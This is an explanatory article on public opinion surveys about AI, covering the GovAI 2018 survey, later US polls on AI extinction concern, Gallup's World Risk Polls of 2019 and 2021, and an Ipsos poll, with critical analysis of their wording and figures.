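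Thirty-one percent of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% did not know. Supporters' lead was barely outside the margin of error. Eleven percent were strongly opposed and 8% were strongly supportive. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was almost exactly zero, while the same respondents' average support for AI in general had been about a quarter of a point higher.

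Zhang and Dafoe found more support for developing high-level machine intelligence among men (39%) than women (25%), among people in households earning over $100,000 (47%) than those in households earning under $30,000 (24%), and among people with computing experience (45%) than those without (23%). These differences remained after they controlled for other characteristics. They highlight the result for women because some writers had claimed that mainly men worry about advanced AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker had offered an evolutionary explanation, and the researcher Kate Crawford had argued that privileged men do not have to face AI's other harms.

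The survey suggests that women are not relaxed about advanced AI, but it is weaker evidence about who fears catastrophe, because a woman may oppose the technology to protect her job. The 14-point gap between men and women is also only slightly wider than the 12-point gap on AI in general, so most of it is not specific to high-level machine intelligence. College graduates liked AI in general more than other people did, but once Zhang and Dafoe held that general attitude constant, graduates were less favourable to high-level machine intelligence.

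Zhang and Dafoe next asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could exist oneday, and to judge its overall effect on humanity in the long run. Thirty-four percent expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Twenty-seven percent expected benefit, including 5% who chose "extremely good". (The summary's rounded figures, 21% and 5%, add up to 26%.) Another 21% expected a more or less neutral effect, and 18% did not know. Since more people expected harm than opposed development, at least 7% of respondents must have expected harm without opposing development. Perhaps they thought it would happen anyway, or that the harm was too distant to worry about.

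The 12% is not directly comparable with the AI researchers' figure of 9%, because members of the public each picked one outcome, while each researcher divided 100% among five. The 9% is the average probability the researchers gave to the worst outcome. If every researcher had given extinction a 9% chance and a good outcome 60%, the average would be 9%, but none of them would have chosen extinction if asked to pick one outcome.

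The public's answers are consistent with a wide range of average probabilities for the worst outcome. If everyone picked the outcome they thought most likely, the roughly 14% of those answering who picked the worst of the five must each have given it at least 20%. The public's average would then be about 3% if everybody else gave it zero, or about 57% if the 14% were certain and everybody else gave it just under 50%. The option also combined extinction with extremely bad outcomes that fell well short of it.

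Zhang and Dafoe tried to work around this problem by converting the researchers' probabilities into an expected score on the public's scale. They report 0.08 for the researchers and −0.17 for the public. The researchers probably were more optimistic than the public, but 0.08 looks too low. On average, they gave 27% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad", and those two outcomes alone contribute 2 × (0.27 − 0.09) = 0.36. The milder outcomes should raise the score further, because the researchers' median was 25% for "on balance good" and 10% for "on balance bad". Zhang and Dafoe may have divided the total by the number of outcomes, which would reduce a score of about 0.5 to 0.1. If so, the researchers were considerably more optimistic than the published comparison suggests.

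Experts were still more optimistic than the public in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### AI among 15 global risks

In the GovAI survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about global risks before they defined AI. They described global risks as uncertain events that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. Each respondent estimated how likely five of 15 risks were to occur within ten years and rated the damage each would do from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

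The 573 people who rated harmful consequences of AI gave them an average likelihood of 44% over the next ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. Natural disasters ranked highest, at 70%. The average damage score for AI was 2.2, between moderate and severe, and only the failure to address climate change scored as low. These low ratings are puzzling because respondents later gave machines better than the median human at almost everything an even chance of arriving within the same ten years, and more of them expected harm from such machines than good.

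The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* offers two explanations. The average American may not see AI as a substantial global risk. Or Americans may worry about advanced AI in the long run but not expect it to cause harm within ten years, even if it is developed by then.

Zhang and Dafoe add a calculation that points the other way. If catastrophic risk from AI comes only from high-level machine intelligence, they write, the answers imply an 80% risk once such machines exist. They do not show their working, but it must be close to this. The overall chance of harm is

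P(harm) = P(machines) × P(harm, given machines) + P(no machines) × P(harm, given no machines).

Their assumption makes the last term zero. Then 0.44 = 0.54 × P(harm, given machines), which gives 81%.

The result depends almost entirely on assuming that respondents saw no chance of harm without high-level machine intelligence. They had read about "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", which ordinary AI could cause by destroying jobs or crashing a power grid. If they gave such harm a 30% chance without high-level machine intelligence, the conditional risk falls to (0.44 − 0.46 × 0.30) / 0.54, or 56%. If they thought high-level machine intelligence made no difference to the chance of harm, the conditional risk is 44%.

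The calculation also relies on taking the percentages literally, which Zhang and Dafoe advise against. Added together, the average likelihoods imply that about eight of the 15 global risks would occur within a decade. Besides the pull of the middle answers, Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have read "significant negative impact" loosely. Dividing an inflated 44% by a forecast that many people may also have picked from the middle of the scale does not measure anyone's belief. The resulting 80% also does not mean an 80% chance of catastrophe, since the typical rating of the damage was closer to moderate than severe.

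Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the size of the harm in question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the public gave 35%. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the median expert gave 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly.

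### Later polls on extinction and superhuman AI

Later pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether they are concerned about extinction, which yields much higher percentages than asking what they expect to happen. YouGov polled 20,810 adults and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" without naming AI, 41% were concerned. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 73% concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

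People can be concerned about something they think is improbable, as most people who buy fire insurance are. Lakshya Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, conducted in May and June 2026, comes closer to measuring belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is more than twice the 12% of 2018, but respondents in 2018 had to pick one outcome from a list, while Jain's only had to call extinction likely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is a harsh description of the rest, since someone can take extinction seriously and still put the cost of living and healthcare first.

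News reports add their own wording to poll results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans have that fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same poll, describes about two-thirds as warning of a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered what seems to be the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

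Opposition to building very advanced AI also appears to have grown. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, compared with the 27% of adults who opposed high-level machine intelligence in 2018. Some of that difference must come from the wording of the questions. "Superintelligent" suggests something well beyond the median human, and the newer question mentions companies, which many Americans distrust. But other polls also point to unease about the pace of development. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop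 it, an option Zhang and Dafoe had not offered.

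## The 2019 World Risk Poll on whether AI will help or harm

Most of these polls covered only Americans. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked people in 142 countries and territories one question about AI, including in many developing countries with little or no earlier polling on the subject. Gallup ran the poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Between 8 May 2019 and 17 January 2020, 154,195 people answered, according to Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*.

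Gallup drew probability samples of residents aged 15 and over. Interviewers visited people at home in most countries and telephoned them in places where at least 80% of the population had a phone or where telephone polling was customary. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reports in its methodology that most countries had about 1,000 interviews, China and India had more than 3,000 each, and Jamaica had 501, the only total below 1,000.

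### A question without a definition

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) describes how Gallup wrote the questionnaire. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 experts and then tested a draft in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They held 90 pilot interviews and 90 cognitive interviews, in which people answer questions and explain how they understood them.

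The draft questionnaire already described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". In the cognitive interviews, Gallup asked people how much they knew about such machines, then asked those who knew at least a little how harmful the machines could be to their country and to themselves. People with little education had trouble with the list of technologies, and many thought a "self-driving vehicle" was one they drove themselves. Gallup's researchers recommended adding simple explanations. In the pilot interviews, some less-educated people still found AI hard to understand.

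The final questionnaire did not explain AI or ask respondents how much they knew about it. Gallup asked everyone whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years, and invited anyone without an opinion to say so. If respondents asked what AI meant, interviewers told them to go by their own understanding. This rule kept thousands of interviewers from improvising definitions in more than 100 languages, but as a result nobody knows what respondents had in mind. Gallup also asked only about the balance of effects, so someone who expected large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe would presumably answer "mostly help".

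### The world average and China

The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) found in its full report on the poll that 41% of people expected AI to mostly help, 30% expected it to mostly harm, and 29% took neither side. Opinion on nuclear power was almost identical, with 40% expecting it to help and 29% expecting harm. Genetically modified food was much less popular. Only 21% expected it to help, while 48% expected harm.

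The world figures weight each country by population, so they depend heavily on China, which has about a fifth of the world's adults. In China, 59% expected AI to help and only 9% expected it to harm, the lowest share in any country. Without China, the average would be about 36% help ((0.41 − 0.20 × 0.59) / 0.80) and 35% harm.

The table uses the regional results that Neudert and colleagues calculated. The last column leaves out everyone who did not choose a side.

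| Region, 2019 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither or no view | "Help" among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 30% | 84% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | 28% | 57% |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | 29% | 54% |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | 30% | 51% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 36% | 48% |
| North America | 41% | 47% | 12% | 47% |
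| Europe | 38% | 43% | 20% | 47% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | 25% | 35% |

In North America 47% of people expected harm, compared with 33% in South Asia, but the two regions were practically the same among people who expected either help or harm. East Asia and Latin America stand out on both measures. Opinion also varied within Europe, and the 51% who expected harm in Southern Europe was the highest share of any region in the foundation's report.

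### Age, gender and occupation

The Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that younger people were more likely to see AI as beneficial, and suggests that they may be more comfortable with new technology. Among women, 42% of those aged 15 to 29 expected AI to help, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over. But the share of women expecting harm was 30% or 31% in every age group. Older women were instead more likely to have no opinion (41%, compared with 27% of the youngest).

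Older men were less likely than younger men to expect harm (25% and 30%). Among men who chose either help or harm, the oldest and youngest groups were about equally optimistic (62% and 61%). Among women who did so, the older group was less optimistic than the younger (47% and 58%), so age mattered somewhat, but mostly because older people more often had no view.

The same problem affects occupations. Neudert and colleagues describe executives and professionals as among the most enthusiastic, with 47% and 44% expecting AI to help, and manufacturing and service workers as less confident, at 35% each. They note that manufacturing and services have a long history of automation. Among farmers and other agricultural workers, 38% expected help and only 28% expected harm, so those who chose a side were as optimistic as executives who did (58% and 57%). Many farmers live in Asia and Africa, so their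 answers may reflect their country more than their work.

### National income and trust in scientists

A country's wealth seemed to make little difference to views of AI. In high-income economies, 44% of people expected AI to help, compared with 45% in low-income economies. The gap was about 20 points for genetically modified food, which people in poorer countries viewed more favourably.

This comparison includes only rich and poor countries, though. Since the world figure was 41%, the average in middle-income countries must have been lower, even with China's 59% included. Most of Latin America and South Asia, where 26% and 31% expected AI to help, falls into this middle group. Optimism may therefore have been lowest in middle-income countries.

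The foundation also notes that East Asia includes leading AI developers, such as China, Japan and South Korea. But the United States leads in AI too, and Northern Americans were among the most pessimistic respondents.

A third explanation is distrust of science. The foundation compared each country's answers with its score for trust in scientists in the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey. More people expected AI to do harm in countries with lower trust, which the foundation summarised as "Sceptical about science, sceptical about AI." This pattern across countries may not hold for individuals. In a country with low trust and high pessimism, the pessimists could be the people who trust scientists and have read their warnings. The two sets of answers come from separate surveys, so nobody can check whether the same people held both views. Corruption, inequality or bad experiences with earlier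 technologies could also make a population wary of both scientists and AI.

### Response rates, wording and a claim about government

The median response rate was 6% in Northern America, 7% in Northern and Western Europe and 80% in Central and Western Africa, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Gallup weighted the answers by age, gender and, where it had reliable data, education or social status. Weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who refuse an interview and people of the same age and schooling who accept one. But low response alone does not explain the regional pattern, because the rate was also only 14% in Eastern Asia, where respondents were optimistic about AI.

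Translation adds uncertainty that the margins of error do not include. Independent reviewers checked the translations, but a machine that "can think" may still sound plausible in one language and absurd or sinister in another.

The wording probably mattered in English too. About two-thirds of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect in Northeastern University and Gallup's survey from the spring of 2019. In the World Risk Poll, begun that spring, only 41% of Northern Americans expected it to mostly help. The two percentages may not have the same base, but a gap this large suggests that people find thinking machines less appealing than AI in general. The word "robots" may not explain the gap, since Zhang and Dafoe found that replacing it with "AI" did not significantly change how many Americans wanted careful management.

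Neudert and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, presented the answers as attitudes to "AI decision making" and concluded that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince citizens that investing in such systems was worthwhile. That may be true, but Gallup's question did not mention government, public services or automated decisions about citizens. Respondents would have answered "mostly harm" whether they feared factory robots or an algorithm assessing benefit claims.

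### The Ipsos poll of 27 countries

Better evidence on government comes from a poll that Ipsos (2019) conducted for the World Economic Forum, the organisation known for its annual meeting in Davos. Ipsos surveyed 20,107 adults online in 27 countries in the spring of 2019. (Its press release gives two different sets of dates.) It defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines and asked whether people agreed with four statements:

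| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of AI needs stricter regulation | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| I am worried about the use of AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Government's use of AI needs stricter limits | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| AI should be banned altogether | 19% | 48% | 33% |

More people wanted stricter rules for companies than said they were worried, so some of the support for regulation came from people who did not say they were worried. Differences by age, education and gender were small, with women 5 percentage points more likely than men to be worried.

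A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about it, so Ipsos's 41% who were worried and Gallup's 41% who expected AI to help are compatible. The two "global" averages also describe different populations. Ipsos gave every country equal weight, so Hungary counted as much as India. South Africa was the only country it polled in sub-Saharan Africa. Ipsos says its samples represented the general working-age population in only 15 of the 27 countries. In the other 12, they were more urban, educated or affluent. Its description of the result as the view of "adults across the world" is therefore too broad.

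### The 2021 poll and the reversal in Eastern Africa

Gallup asked about AI again in 2021, interviewing 125,911 people in 121 countries, 119 of which it had also polled in 2019. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports that 39% expected AI to mostly help and 28% to mostly harm. In the countries in both polls, the 2019 figures were 40% and 30%, so world opinion appeared stable.

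The question had changed, however. In 2019 AI came third in a list, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 it had a question to itself, which presented such machines as already existing and added that they could think and decide "on their own". The regional results also changed much more than the world average:

| Region | Help / harm, 2019 | Help / harm, 2021 | "Help" among those choosing a side, 2019 and 2021 |
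|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 59% / 11% | 57% / 13% | 84%, 81% |
| Southern Europe | 37% / 51% | 44% / 35% | 42%, 56% |
| Northern America | 41% / 47% | 33% / 34% | 47%, 49% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% / 49% | 30% / 34% | 35%, 47% |
| Eastern Africa | 45% / 30% | 22% / 51% | 60%, 30% |

In Northern America, the shares of people who expected AI to help and to harm both fell, because about a third now took neither side, up from 12%. The balance between optimists and pessimists there barely changed. People in Southern Europe and Latin America became more optimistic, while opinion in Eastern Africa reversed.

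One faulty national sample cannot explain the reversal, since majorities in Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%) all expected harm. The new wording alone is also a poor explanation because it would have had to alarm Eastern Africans while reassuring Southern Europeans, although differences in translation could have had that effect. The pandemic also disrupted interviewing in 2021, and the two polls did not cover exactly the same countries in each region. Opinion may have changed, but a swing of more than 20 points in two years, on a subject many respondents knew little about, probably came at least partly from how the survey was conducted.

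The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries expected harm, and suggests that some may see AI as reinforcing global inequality and discrimination. Those problems existed in 2019 too, when people in low-income countries were slightly more optimistic than people in rich ones, which casts doubt on the foundation's explanation.

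Internet access may be a better predictor of whether people expect AI to help. In 2021, 44% of people with access expected it to help, compared with 28% of those without. Among people with primary education or less, the figure was 34% overall and 43% for those with access. Differences in access may also explain why a later Ipsos poll seems to conflict with Gallup's. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reports greater optimism in emerging economies, but online polls there miss people without internet access, who are the least optimistic.

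Religious people were also more pessimistic about AI. Among Americans who called religion important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of other Americans. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with trust in scientists because it compares individuals within one country, though religious and non-religious Americans also differ in age, education and politics. The worldwide gap, 32% against 48%, is harder to interpret because many of the people who call religion unimportant live in Eastern Asia, where people were more optimistic about AI.

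Gallup ran the World Risk Poll again in 2023 and 2025. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists AI among the subjects added in earlier polls, but not among the main priorities for 2025. Even if Gallup repeats the question, the results will be hard to compare with those from 2019, because Gallup used an opt-in online panel in China in both 2023 and 2025, and China has the greatest influence on the world average.
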